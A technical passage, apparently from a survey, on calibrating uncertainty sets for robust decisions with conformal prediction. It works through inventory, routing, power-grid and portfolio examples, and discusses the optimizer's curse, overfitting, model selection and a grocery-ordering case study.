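| Ellipsoid | Robustness | 90.8% | 1.03 | −0.077 |

The certificates fell by 69% and 84%, but the average gain rose by less than 0.01 percentage points a day. The method would therefore help an investor who must hold capital against the certificate far more than one who cares only about returns. On a battery-charging problem with uncertain electricity prices, the method again came closest to the robustness target and had lower losses than sets calibrated for coverage.

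#### Regret

Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision in hindsight. A bound on regret is simple to calibrate for a planner who follows only the point forecast. Suppose that on each of 19 days a driver takes the route with the shortest forecast time, then records how many minutes the best route would have saved. The 18th smallest of these numbers bounds tomorrow's regret with 90% probability, by the usual rank argument.

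This bound doesn't help the driver choose a better route. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) proves that the corresponding uncertainty set is useless for changing a linear decision. The set contains every outcome for which the forecast's choice has low regret, no matter how much better that choice is than the alternatives. Any other decision therefore has unlimited worst-case regret unless the planner can bound the costs separately.

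They instead calibrate SPO+, an upper bound on regret that Elmachtoub and Grigas devised for training forecasters. For actual costs *c*, forecast costs *ĉ* and the best decision in hindsight x*(c), it is

the largest value of (c − 2ĉ)·x over all allowed decisions *x*, plus (2ĉ − c)·x*(c).

Suppose there are two routes with forecasts of 55 and 60 minutes, so the driver takes the first. If the second turns out to be *m* minutes faster, the score is *m* + 10, where 10 is twice the forecast gap. If the first is faster by *m* minutes, the score is *m* − 10, or zero if that is negative. A calibrated threshold of 16 therefore gives a set in which the second route is at most 6 minutes faster and at most 26 minutes slower than the first.

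Both routes now have finite worst-case regret, 6 minutes for the first and 26 for the second. A single driver should still take the first. A firm with many vans can lower its worst average regret slightly, to 4.9 minutes per van, by sending about 19% of them along the second route. If the threshold had been 10 or less, the first route would have been best for every outcome in the set, and the firm could have sent every van along it.

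The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the decision based on the forecast alone has regret no higher than the threshold. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which the planner fills a fixed capacity with whole or partial items of uncertain value. Compared with following the forecast, adjusting the decision reduced the 95% quantile of regret by 9.1% and the average of the worst 5% of regrets by 13.1%. When they allowed only corner solutions, like sending every van the same way, the method changed just 10% of decisions.

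#### Broken limits on a power grid

Grid operators care more about whether a schedule will work than about its worst-case cost. In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) schedule generators and reserves 15 minutes ahead with uncertain wind power. They learn the uncertainty set's centre and shape from past data, then choose its size by counting how often the resulting schedule would have broken a reserve or transmission limit.

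The count of violations can rise as the set grows, which complicates the choice of size. Suppose the shop must keep its cost to 90 or less. It orders 110 units with an interval from 80 to 120, and 130 units with an interval from 40 to 160. Each order meets the limit for every demand in its own interval. But if demand is 30, which is outside both intervals, the order of 110 costs 80 and the order of 130 costs 100, so the larger interval leads to a violation that the smaller one avoids.

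Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to losses other than misses, requires that the loss never rise as the set grows. Stratigakos and colleagues restore this property by counting a violation at a given size if one occurs at that size or at any larger candidate size. They then choose the smallest size whose corrected count is low enough, which means at most 74 violations for 1,500 calibration cases and a 5% limit. If the data are exchangeable and the largest candidate set never leads to a violation, the probability of a violation on a new case is at most 5%. The corrected count never exceeds the number of misses, so this method never needs a larger set than coverage calibration does, except for rounding to the nearest candidate size.

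The tests used a small grid with five connection points and a larger one with 73. On the small grid, coverage calibration kept schedules within their limits 8.5 percentage points more often than the target required, on average. Decision calibration reduced this excess to 4.0 points. On the larger grid, it reduced the average distance from the target from 12.0 points to 6.8. Schedules based on coverage calibration cost about 0.7% more than those based on decision calibration on the small grid, and about 5% more on the larger one.

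Coverage closer to the target also leaves less room for error. On the larger grid, decision-calibrated ellipsoids had the lowest cost but fell less than one percentage point short of the 90% and 95% targets. A different set shape met every target at a 0.9% higher cost. For the largest sets on this grid, some cases had no workable schedule, so the researchers let those schedules exceed limits at a heavy penalty, which may invalidate the formal guarantee.

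### Training the shape on decision cost

If a badly fitting shape causes the waste, another remedy is to learn a better shape and keep the coverage guarantee. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, do this by including the whole sequence from forecast to decision in the training. Each training step uses a small batch of past cases:

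1. Divide the batch in two, and use one half to set the conformal threshold.
2. For each case in the other half, build the uncertainty set and solve for the robust decision.
3. Calculate what that decision actually cost.
4. Adjust the forecasting model in the direction that reduces this cost, tracing the effect back through both the solver and the threshold.

Training from scratch sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, so they first train the model in the ordinary way. Afterwards they set the final threshold on separate calibration data, which gives the resulting set the usual marginal coverage guarantee.

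The method works with boxes and ellipsoids, but it can also learn almost any convex set. To learn these sets, Yeh and colleagues use a neural network whose output is convex in the uncertain quantities. Finding the worst case over such a set is a linear program, so the robust problem stays tractable.

In their main experiment, a battery operator trades on the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices. The objective is the cost of trading plus penalties for charging fast and for straying far from half charge. Across four coverage targets from 80% to 99%, the learned convex sets improved this objective by up to 42% over the best separately trained box and by up to 209% over the best ellipsoid. Improvements above 100% are possible because the objective is a net cost, which can be negative. Coverage stayed close to the target when days were split at random between training and testing.

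The more realistic test used the first 80% of days for training and the last 20% for testing. Coverage then fell below the target, more so for ellipsoids and learned convex sets than for boxes. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the flexible shapes overfitted the earlier period. Training on decision cost still gave the best objective value, but an operator who needs the stated coverage should be cautious about the most flexible shapes.

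*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that learns the faces of a polyhedral uncertainty set. Each face limits a weighted sum of the forecast errors, and the conformity score is the largest of these sums, each with its own offset. For the storeroom, training could find the face that limits total demand. The method chooses the weights and offsets to minimise the average worst-case cost, then recalculates the threshold on independent data so that the final set has at least 1 − α coverage. In an illustration comparing three sets with 85% coverage, the learned set had a lower worst-case loss because it avoided the directions with high losses.

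The exact training problem has a yes-or-no variable for every past case, so it quickly becomes too large to solve. Chen and colleagues approximate it by replacing these variables with a smooth penalty and processing the data in small batches.

A third group of methods trains the set for a reserve problem and omits the final calibration. Stratigakos and colleagues adapted two of these methods for their small grid, drawing on work by Mieth and Poor and by Wang and colleagues. Training minimises operating cost plus a penalty based on the average size of the worst violations. This penalty is stricter than one based on the probability of a violation, but easier to optimise. At a 70% target, the learned sets kept schedules within their limits at least 94% of the time, compared with about 75% for an ellipsoid whose size was calibrated on violations. The cheaper learned set cost about 3.6% more than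 that ellipsoid on average.

A coverage requirement limits how well an uncertainty set with a simple shape can perform, even if the set is well trained. In the stock experiment by Hu and colleagues, training ellipsoids on the certificate while keeping 90% coverage reduced the certificate from 6.35 to 5.00. Dropping the coverage requirement reduced it to 1.03.

### Choosing the protection level

All of these methods take α as given. Most planners pick 5% or 10% by convention, although the best level depends on how much performance they give up for protection. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) starts with set sizes instead. The planner lists several, and the method estimates how often each set would miss the true outcome and how much regret it would cause.

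The shop's regret equals its cost, because its cost would be zero with perfect foresight. The following table assumes that daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and falls between 80 and 120 on 90% of days. The shop always places the robust order for its interval.

| Days outside the interval | Margin | Order | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±8 | 104 | 16.4 |
| 20% | ±16 | 108 | 15.5 |
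| 10% | ±20 | 110 | 15.6 |
| 5% | ±24 | 112 | 16.1 |
| 1% | ±31 | 116 | 17.9 |
| 0.1% | ±40 | 120 | 21.0 |

The shop can rule out the first row, because the second has both fewer misses and less regret. Among the other rows, it has to weigh misses against regret. Moving from 20% misses to 10% adds almost nothing to regret here, while moving from 1% to 0.1% adds 3.1 a day. A shop that cares only about average cost should choose a level near 20%, and one with a contract that penalises misses might accept a regret of 17.9 a day.

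A real shop has to estimate these figures from calibration data. For a given set size, the estimate is

(*n* × average loss on the calibration cases + *B*)/(*n* + 1),

where *B* is the largest possible loss. The extra *B* treats the new case as if it had gone as badly as possible. For misses, *B* is 1, so eight misses in 99 days give an estimate of 9%. If average regret over the same days is 15 and can't exceed 200, the estimate is 16.85.

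If the data are exchangeable and the size is fixed in advance, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true risk, but a single estimate can still be too low. For independent data, Zhou and Zhu give an allowance to add to the estimate. At 95% confidence, it raises the estimated miss rate by about 16 percentage points for 100 cases and about 5 points for 1,000. A shop with a few months of data can therefore use the estimates to compare levels, but shouldn't quote them as firm guarantees.

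The estimates lose their guarantee when the planner uses them to choose a level, as with any choice made on calibration data. Zhou and Zhu therefore use one half of the data to show the planner the trade-off and the other half to report the risks of the chosen level.

In simulated linear programming, newsvendor, portfolio and shortest-path problems, the method selected the level that best suited a stated preference between misses and regret. The selected levels came close to the true optimum, even though the calibration sets were small. Three methods that aimed for 5% misses, including ordinary conformal prediction, had few misses but high regret. This comparison favours the new method, because the other three did not use the preference by which they were judged. But it does show how much regret a conventional 5% target can add for a planner who would accept more misses.

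When the largest possible regret is unknown, as it often is, Zhou and Zhu use the largest regret in the sample instead. This worked well in their tests but has no formal guarantee, so it is risky for a planner whose costs occasionally become very large.

### The case for plain coverage

A set calibrated for one decision may be useless for another. Suppose the storeroom's planner keeps the ellipsoid but shrinks it until total demand stays within the allowance on 90% of days. If a colleague then uses the smaller set to stock ten separate shelves, it allows about 13 units above the forecast for each product, and all ten shelves have enough stock on only 35% of days. The original set, with 90% coverage, would have protected both planners. A forecasting team that serves purchasing, staffing and transport departments can't calibrate for each department without knowing its costs and constraints.

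An interval calibrated for coverage also stays valid when costs change. If the shop's cost per missing unit rises from 3 to 9, it can keep its interval from 80 to 120 and raise its order from 110 to 116. Without recalibrating, it knows that its cost will stay within 36 on at least 90% of days. A planner who had calibrated on violations would have to solve the problem again for every past case and candidate size. In the power-grid study, that could mean solving 60,000 scheduling problems, although they can be solved in parallel.

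An outside auditor can check coverage using only the published intervals and the outcomes. Checking robustness also requires the cost function, the constraints and the decision the planner would have made each time. A regulator may not have access to these, and the firm may have changed them since.

The extra protection can be useful too. In the two-asset example, suppose the spread of returns grows by half after calibration. The robustness of the set with 90% coverage falls from 98% to about 92%, while the set calibrated to 90% robustness drops to about 80%. But this margin is accidental. It depends on the number of uncertain quantities and the shape of the set, and the shop with one product has none. A planner who expects the data to change would do better to choose a margin deliberately.

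Sun and colleagues valued the convenience of keeping prediction and calibration separate, but Yeh and colleagues argue that this separation comes "at a substantial cost". The size of the penalty varies greatly. Coverage calibration added less than 1% to operating costs on the small power grid, where the uncertainty set had a reasonable shape and most of the money went on energy, but it made the certificate for the stock portfolios three to six times as large.

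People making different decisions can still share one model. Stratigakos and colleagues train the centre and shape of their sets without reference to the decision, so only the size depends on it. A forecasting team could publish such a model with a 90% coverage threshold for general use, and a department that repeats the same costly decision every day could calibrate its own threshold.

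## How decisions overfit the point forecast

A decision overfits the point forecast when it treats errors in the forecast as facts about the outcome. A calibrated interval reduces this overfitting but doesn't always remove it. Four faults can cause it: picking an option because its forecast happens to be too favourable, measuring errors on the training data, centring the interval on a biased forecast, and using the calibration data to choose the model or uncertainty set. A wider interval may hide any of these faults, but each has a more precise remedy.

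### Picking the option with the luckiest forecast

Suppose a firm must choose one of ten delivery routes. All ten would take 60 minutes tomorrow, but the firm doesn't know this. Its forecasts have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and no bias. The firm takes the route with the lowest forecast. The lowest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the firm expects a trip of about 52 minutes on average, but the trip takes 60.

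Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a planner who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favors options whose values were overestimated. The expected shortfall grows with the number of equally good options, from 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

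The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and measured the spacing in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These are the corrected figures. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of one and 0.05 at a gap of two, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced those values to an error in their simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the gap grows than they first reported.

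An outcome can fall short of its forecast even when the choice was sound. If ten routes are equally fast, the firm loses nothing by picking any of them, although it may promise customers a delivery time that it can't meet. Choices get worse when some forecasts are less precise than others, because a noisy forecast can more easily make an option look outstanding.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a typical value, and to pull harder when the estimate is less precise. If route times vary around an average *m* with standard deviation τ, and a forecast has an error with standard deviation σ, then with normal distributions

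adjusted forecast = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (forecast − m).

Suppose *m* is 60 minutes and τ is 5. One route has a forecast of 50 minutes with σ = 10, and another has a forecast of 52 with σ = 3. The adjusted forecasts are 58 and 54.1, so the firm should take the second route. If all the forecasts were equally precise, the adjustment would correct the promised time but leave the ranking unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, likewise finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate of the winner's value or low regret from the choice.

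A forecaster that already makes this adjustment causes no disappointment, because the routes it forecasts at 52 minutes take 52 minutes on average. The firm can check for the curse by comparing the average signed error on the routes it chose with the average on all routes. An average near zero on all routes but not on the chosen ones suggests the curse.

The same bias appears when a planner optimises directly on past data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision chosen to minimise average cost over a sample will, on average, look cheaper on that sample than it really is. Suppose the steady shop, where demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 90 to 110, picks the order that would have cost least over 19 past days. Averaged over possible records, that order costs 7.1 a day on those days and 7.9 a day afterwards. The best possible order costs 7.5 a day.

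#### Coverage for the chosen option

Giving each route its own interval doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of its forecast. The chosen route's interval contains the true time only if none of the ten forecasts is more than 1.645 standard deviations too low. The probability of that is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

A shortfall this large can occur in real data. In a house-price application, *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) reports that intervals with a 90% target covered only 61.5% of the selected houses. The paper's method calibrates only on past cases that the same selection rule would have picked, which raised coverage to 91.4%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, extend the idea to any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, including rules that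 solve an optimisation problem. Their sets have exact finite-sample coverage given that the rule selected the case.

A joint set's coverage also applies to the chosen route. If all ten intervals extend 2.56 standard deviations, they contain all ten times together with 90% probability, so the chosen route's interval contains its time with at least that probability, however the solver picks the route. This guarantee is an average over good and bad choices. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) simulated data with one truly best option and widened the 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction. Coverage was still too low in the datasets where the selection rule picked another option.

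### Measuring errors on the training data

A flexible model fits some of the noise in its training data, so its errors there are too small. A linear regression shows by how much. Suppose the planner has 100 past cases, 50 inputs that are independent normal variables, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 50 coefficients to adjust, least squares absorbs half of the noise variance:

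- The training errors have an average variance of 1 − 50/100 = 0.5.
- Errors on new cases have an average variance of 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02, because the estimated coefficients are themselves noisy.

Errors on new cases are therefore about twice as large as those on the training data. An interval that contains 90% of the training errors has a margin of about 1.645 × √0.5 = 1.16. That is only 0.82 standard deviations of the new errors, so the interval contains about 59% of them if they are normally distributed. The conformal "+ 1" correction adds less than a percentage point because it only changes which training error sets the margin, and the training errors are themselves too small.

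| Errors used to set the margin | Typical margin | Coverage of new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training errors, 100 cases | 1.16 | 59% |
| Held-out errors, 80 cases for fitting and 20 for calibration | 2.9 | 90.5% |
| Leave-one-out errors, as in the jackknife+ | 2.35 | About 90% |

Calibrating on held-out cases corrects the coverage, but the model is still less accurate because it has so many coefficients. Fitting on 80 cases makes the coefficients even noisier, so the margin is wide. Refitting the model with one case left out at a time makes better use of such a small record.

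The problem is less severe in simpler models. With ten inputs instead of 50, the training-error interval covers about 86% of new cases. With 100 inputs, the regression passes through every training point, so the margin is zero. Robust optimisation over that interval is then the same as predict-then-optimise, whatever coverage the planner asked for.

Overfitting shows up as a gap between coverage on the training cases and coverage on later ones. This gap appears immediately, whereas one caused by changes in customers builds up over time. For ordinary linear regression with normal noise, textbook formulas correct for the number of coefficients. Neural networks and boosted trees have no equally simple correction, so a planner who uses them needs errors from cases that weren't used to fit the model.

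### Centring the interval on a biased forecast

Calibrating the interval on held-out errors gives the right coverage even when the forecast is biased, but the decision can still be poor. If the interval extends *q* on either side of the forecast *f*, the shop's robust order is *f* + *q*/2. Any bias in *f* shifts the order by the same amount, and the extra width caused by the bias always raises the order.

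The earlier shop's forecasts are 10 units too low on average, and a second shop's are 10 units too high on average. Both shops' forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, so absolute errors give both a 90% margin of about 23 units. The table shows each shop's average daily cost. The signed-error interval is formed by adding the 5% and 95% quantiles of demand minus forecast to the forecast.

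| Basis for the order | Forecasts 10 too low | Forecasts 10 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| 90% interval from absolute errors | 14.7 | 21.7 |
| 90% interval from signed errors | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Best possible order | 12.7 | 12.7 |

When the forecasts are too high, using the absolute-error interval does worse than using no interval. The forecast already exceeds average demand by 10, which is close to the right adjustment given the costs, and the interval adds another 11 units. A coverage check wouldn't reveal this problem, since both intervals contain demand on 90% of days, but an average signed error clearly different from zero would. Calibrating on signed errors removes the bias if it is constant.

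#### How the width changes the role of the forecast

The width of the interval determines how closely the decision follows the forecast. Suppose the shop's demand can't exceed 200 units, and the forecasts for two days are 60 and 140. With a margin of 5, the shop orders 62.5 and 142.5, almost what it would order from the forecasts alone. With a margin of 100, and the intervals cut off at 0 and 200, it orders 120 and 160. With a margin of 200, it orders 150 on both days, so the forecast has no effect.

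In a simulated knapsack problem with a limited budget, Zhao and colleagues found that conformal sets centred on the forecast produced decisions whose value was within 2% of that achieved by predict-then-optimise. An ellipsoidal set that did not depend on the inputs was so large that the planner bought nothing at any coverage target from 60% to 95%.

#### Asymmetric scores

A planner can let the set extend further on one side of the forecast by weighting under-forecasts and over-forecasts differently. In the asymmetric score that Zhao and colleagues describe, the planner must fix both weights before calibration, and a smaller weight extends the interval further on the side where that error occurs. If the shop gives under-forecasts half the weight of over-forecasts, its interval extends twice as far above the forecast as below it.

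This makes sense when the errors are lopsided, for instance because demand sometimes spikes but never collapses. It is a poor way to express lopsided costs, because it counts the cost of shortages twice. The shop's robust order already allows for a missing unit costing three times as much as an unsold one. With normally distributed demand and a symmetric 90% interval from 80 to 120, the order is 110. Halving the weight on under-forecasts changes the interval to about 84 to 132 and the order to 120, which raises the average cost from 15.6 to 21.0.

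### Limiting the loss whether the forecast is right or wrong

Robust optimisation uses the forecast to place the uncertainty set and then treats every point in the set alike. A planner who thinks the forecast value is more likely than values at the edges of the set may want a decision that does well if the forecast is right and tolerably if it is wrong.

For the shop's interval from 80 to 120, any order *a* from 100 to 110 costs a − 100 if demand equals the forecast of 100, and at most 3 × (120 − a) if demand is anywhere in the interval. Ordering 104 instead of 110 saves 6 when the forecast is right but raises the worst-case cost from 30 to 48, so the planner has to balance the cost at the forecast against the worst-case cost.

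Zhao and colleagues offer one way to do so, which they call conformal robust satisficing. The planner names an acceptable cost, and the method finds the decision with the smallest *k* for which

cost ≤ acceptable cost + k × score

for every possible outcome. The score is zero at the forecast, so the decision meets the target when the forecast is right, and *k* limits how quickly the cost can grow as the forecast error does. Say the shop accepts a cost of 10 and demand must lie between 0 and 200. It then orders 110, with k = 2.6. This happens to be the robust order for 80 to 120, but the new bound also holds outside that interval. If 90% of errors are at most 20 units, the cost is at most 10 + 2.6 × 20 = 62 with at least 90% probability. That is a much looser limit than the robust certificate of 30, because a single *k* has to work for extreme demands too.

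#### The 2026 scheduling framework

Alghouass, Balkanski and colleagues (2026), in *A Consistency–Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization*, study the trade-off for a firm that assigns jobs to machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. The firm has an uncertainty set for the processing times and one predicted scenario within it. Two ratios measure a schedule:

- **Consistency** is its finishing time in the predicted scenario, divided by the best possible time for that scenario.
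- **Robustness** is its worst finishing time over the set, divided by the lowest worst time that any schedule could achieve. This is a ratio, unlike the probability that Hu and colleagues call robustness.

When each processing time has its own interval, the firm can achieve a consistency of 1 + 1/λ and a robustness of 1 + λ for any positive λ. With λ = 2, the schedule takes at most 1.5 times the shortest possible time if the prediction is right, and its worst-case time is at most three times the lowest worst-case time any schedule can achieve. With λ = 4, these bounds are 1.25 and 5.

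For identical machines, the construction is short:

1. Find the best schedule for the predicted times and the best schedule for the upper ends of the intervals.
2. Divide each job's predicted time by the first schedule's finishing time, and its upper-end time by the second's. Call these the job's predicted share and worst-case share.
3. If the worst-case share is more than λ times the predicted share, put the job on the machine it has in the second schedule. Otherwise, use its machine in the first.

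On any machine, the jobs from the first schedule take at most the best predicted time. The jobs from the second have worst-case shares that add up to at most 1, so their predicted shares add up to at most 1/λ. The machine's total predicted time is therefore at most 1 + 1/λ times the best predicted time. The same argument with the roles exchanged bounds the worst-case time by 1 + λ times the best worst-case time.

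Alghouass and colleagues also prove that no method can improve much on this trade-off. Even with identical machines and random choices, a method with a consistency of 1 + 1/λ cannot have a robustness below λ/4, for whole numbers λ smaller than the number of machines. If a job's speed can vary arbitrarily from machine to machine, no method can keep both ratios below fixed constants, because the job's predicted and worst-case times may be shortest on different machines. For a budget set, in which only a limited number of jobs can run late, the trade-off becomes 1 + 1/λ and 2 + λ on identical machines. This trade-off disappears when machines have different speeds, even if only one job can be late.

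The framework takes the uncertainty set as given, so a planner could supply a conformal box with 90% joint coverage. With at least 90% probability, the actual finishing time would then be at most 1 + λ times the best worst-case time. The schedule also remains good when the prediction is slightly wrong. If every actual time is within a factor of 1.1 of its prediction, a schedule with a consistency of 1.5 takes at most 1.1² × 1.5, or about 1.8, times the best time in hindsight.

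#### Using coverage to decide how much to trust the forecast

The framework leaves the choice of λ to the planner. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, use an interval's coverage to make a similar choice. They study decisions that a planner makes while events unfold, such as whether to keep renting skis or buy them without knowing how long the season will last. Let *C* be the worst ratio of cost to the best cost in hindsight when the interval contains the outcome, and *R* the worst ratio over all outcomes. If the interval misses with probability at most δ, the worst expected ratio is

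(1 − δ) × C + δ × R.

Suppose a cautious rule has C = 1.5 and R = 3, while a trusting one has C = 1.25 and R = 5. If C is weighted by the probability that the interval covers the outcome and R by the probability that it doesn't, the cautious rule is better at 80% coverage (1.8 against 2.0), but the trusting rule is better at 95% (1.44 against 1.58). This calculation includes the damage done when the outcome falls outside the interval, which ordinary robust optimisation leaves out, so it needs a finite bound on that damage.

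### Choosing a model or set on the calibration data

Choosing a forecaster by its calibration errors partly selects for luck, and the loss of coverage can be large when there are many candidates. Suppose a planner calibrates 20 equally good forecasters with independent errors, each on 100 cases at a 90% target. The intervals with the smallest margin cover only about 84% of new cases on average. The loss is usually smaller in practice because real forecasters tend to make similar errors. The symptom is a coverage shortfall on later data that grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with a larger calibration set.

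Changing the target coverage has a similar effect. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that a planner who sees a wide 95% interval and settles for 90% loses the coverage guarantee, because the data influenced the choice of level. The paper proposes a confidence band that holds for all levels at once. With 1,000 independent errors and 95% confidence, a standard band of this kind allows actual coverage to differ from the target by up to about 4 percentage points at every level.

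Reusing cases for calibration after a model has learned from them can be worse. Yang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, each reused case lowers the effective rank by one. With 19 fresh cases and 20 reused ones, the usual rank for a 90% target is 36, but the guaranteed coverage is only (36 − 20)/20, or 80%. If every case is reused, only an infinite threshold guarantees coverage.

#### Selecting first and recalibrating afterwards

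The three-way split that Zhao and colleagues use to choose a set's shape works for any finite list of scores. The planner sets provisional thresholds on a pilot part of the data, picks the candidate with the lowest average worst-case cost on a selection part, and resets that candidate's threshold on a calibration part. This avoids comparing the sets' volumes, which can mislead because different scores use different units and shapes. The guarantee depends only on the calibration part, where the usual rank argument applies because the planner fixed the score before looking at those cases. A candidate can still win because its provisional threshold was low by luck. Recalibration then restores the coverage, but another candidate might have given a lower-cost decision.

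The drawback of splitting the held-out data is a smaller final calibration set. If a shop divides 300 held-out days into three equal parts, it calibrates on 100 of them. The standard deviation of its coverage is then 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 with all 300.

#### Selecting without a further split

Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, use the same cases to select a model and to calibrate it. For each model, their simpler method, E-CROMS, computes a threshold on all the calibration cases, solves the robust problem for each case, and records the loss each decision would have incurred. It then selects the model with the lowest average loss and keeps the threshold already computed for it.

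E-CROMS uses all the data but can lose some coverage as a result. The possible shortfall is of order √(ln *M*/*n*) for *M* models and *n* cases. For 20 models and a 90% target, the bound guarantees roughly 75% coverage with 100 cases and 85% with 1,000. Because the shortfall depends on the logarithm of *M*, adding more models increases it only slightly once there are many.

F-CROMS removes the shortfall by extending full conformal prediction to model selection. For each candidate outcome of the new case, it repeats both the selection and the calibration with that case included. When the candidate is the true outcome, the new case has influenced the selection in the same way as every other case, so coverage is at least 1 − α if the data are exchangeable.

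The drawback of F-CROMS is the amount of computation it requires. With 300 calibration cases, four models and four possible outcomes, it solves 4 × 4 × 301 = 4,816 small robust problems for each new case. That is manageable when the decision is one of four medical actions. For a continuous outcome such as demand, the planner needs an approximation that avoids trying every value.

Bao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated choice between five treatments for five levels of disease severity. E-CROMS exceeded the target miss rate when the sample was small or the list of models long, while F-CROMS stayed close to the target. Both had lower average losses than picking a model at random or using a split version, based on the approach of Yeh and colleagues, that selects the model on one part of the data and calibrates it on the other. F-CROMS had about the same loss as E-CROMS, so its exact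 guarantee required more computing time but added little loss.

A third method, CROiMS, selects a model for each new case by giving more weight to similar past cases. In a test on chest X-rays, the candidates were four neural networks, each trained on 1,000 images with a different mix of conditions. The loss from a wrong action depended on the illness and the action. For example, the loss was 10 for leaving pneumonia untreated and 7 for quarantining the patient instead. With 300 labelled images for selection and calibration, all three methods had lower average losses than the alternatives, and CROiMS had the lowest. Its guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and it needs a good measure of similarity between cases. A hospital that must certify its error rate with 300 images would be safer with F-CROMS.

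## What the comparisons show

Several research teams have compared conformal sets with other methods on the same decisions, but it is harder to tell why one method did better, because the methods usually differ in more than one way. For example, a conformal set around a forecast and an ellipsoid fitted to past demand have different centres and usually different widths. If the conformal set leads to lower costs, conformal calibration may explain little of the difference.

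### Seven days of grocery orders

The most detailed test is a September 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues using data from Dingdong Maicai, a large Chinese online grocer. The public dataset has hourly records for 50,000 combinations of store and product over 97 days. For each combination, a planner must set all seven daily orders before the week begins. Unsold stock carries over at a holding cost and unmet demand is backordered at a shortage cost, so an error on the first day affects every later day.

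The shops recorded sales rather than demand, so one model first estimated the unrecorded demand during stockouts. Another, a deep-learning model, learned from the first 90 days and forecast the last seven. Zhao and colleagues then kept about 7,000 combinations with relatively stable demand, picked 500 at random as test cases and calibrated on the rest.

The conformal sets were compared with an ellipsoid around average past demand, a set fitted to the most similar past cases, and the point forecast alone. The table gives average costs, using the conformal variant with the lowest cost at each coverage target.

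| Coverage target | Conformal | Nearest neighbours | Historical ellipsoid | Point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49.7 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| 70% | 49.8 | 55.1 | 63.1 | 54.5 |
| 80% | 49.9 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 54.5 |
| 90% | 50.3 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 54.5 |

At 90% coverage, the conformal set cost 20.4% less than the nearest-neighbour set, 27.0% less than the historical ellipsoid and 7.7% less than the point forecast. Much of the advantage over the first two arises because their costs rise faster with the coverage target. Going from 60% to 90% coverage added 18% to the cost of the nearest-neighbour set and 12% to that of the historical ellipsoid, but only 1.3% to that of the conformal set. A planner with a good forecast could therefore increase coverage at little extra cost.

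The comparison with the point forecast isolates the effect of adding width, because both methods start from the same forecast. The comparison with the historical ellipsoid mostly reflects where the set is centred. Both comparisons provide little evidence about conformal calibration itself, because with about 6,500 calibration cases the conformal correction changes coverage by less than 0.02 percentage points. Plain quantiles of the same held-out errors would have produced practically the same sets and costs.

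#### Two features that favour the conformal sets

To test how the methods perform under disturbances, Zhao and colleagues multiplied each actual demand in the test cases by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4 before calculating costs. But the factors average 1.1, so they raise demand by 10% on average as well as making it more variable, and both changes favor a planner who orders more than the forecast.

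The shop from earlier sections shows how large this effect can be. Its forecast is 100, and its normally distributed demand falls between 80 and 120 on 90% of days. Ordering 110 instead of 100 saves it 3.8 a day on average. A shop that added 10% to every forecast would also order 110, without any interval. If the same random factors multiply the shop's demand, the saving grows to 12.3. The grocer's saving of 7.7% therefore doesn't show how much protection would have been worth in that week as it actually happened.

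The calibration errors also came from the same seven days as the test cases. If a heatwave raised demand across the country that week, the calibration errors would already reflect it. A real planner, placing orders the evening before, would have only errors from earlier weeks. Zhao and colleagues argue that shared influences such as weather affect calibration and test cases alike and so don't violate exchangeability. Their argument supports the coverage guarantee in the experiment, but it doesn't show that a planner could have had those errors in time.

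#### Shape, scaling and the choice of centre

The conformal variants used boxes, ellipsoids and budget sets, with and without widths scaled by the predicted size of the error. Budget sets had the lowest cost at every target, while decisions made with boxes became more cautious as the target rose. Scaling did not consistently reduce costs or improve coverage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors in the second model, which predicts the size of the forecast errors, may offset part of the benefit.

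A second experiment on the same 500 cases better isolates the effect of the centre. It uses robust satisficing, in which the planner sets an acceptable cost and limits how fast the cost can grow as demand moves away from a reference point. One version uses the forecast as the reference, and the other uses 12 past demand records. Both use the same acceptable cost, distance measure and range of possible demand.

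When the target was set 20% above the lowest possible cost in hindsight, the forecast version found a plan that met it at the reference point in 82% of cases, compared with 28% for the historical version. In the 140 cases where every method found a plan, the actual cost averaged 1.39 times the lowest possible cost with the forecast version and 1.98 times with the historical version. These costs are based on observed demand, without the random factors, so they are stronger evidence for centring on a forecast than the results of the first experiment.

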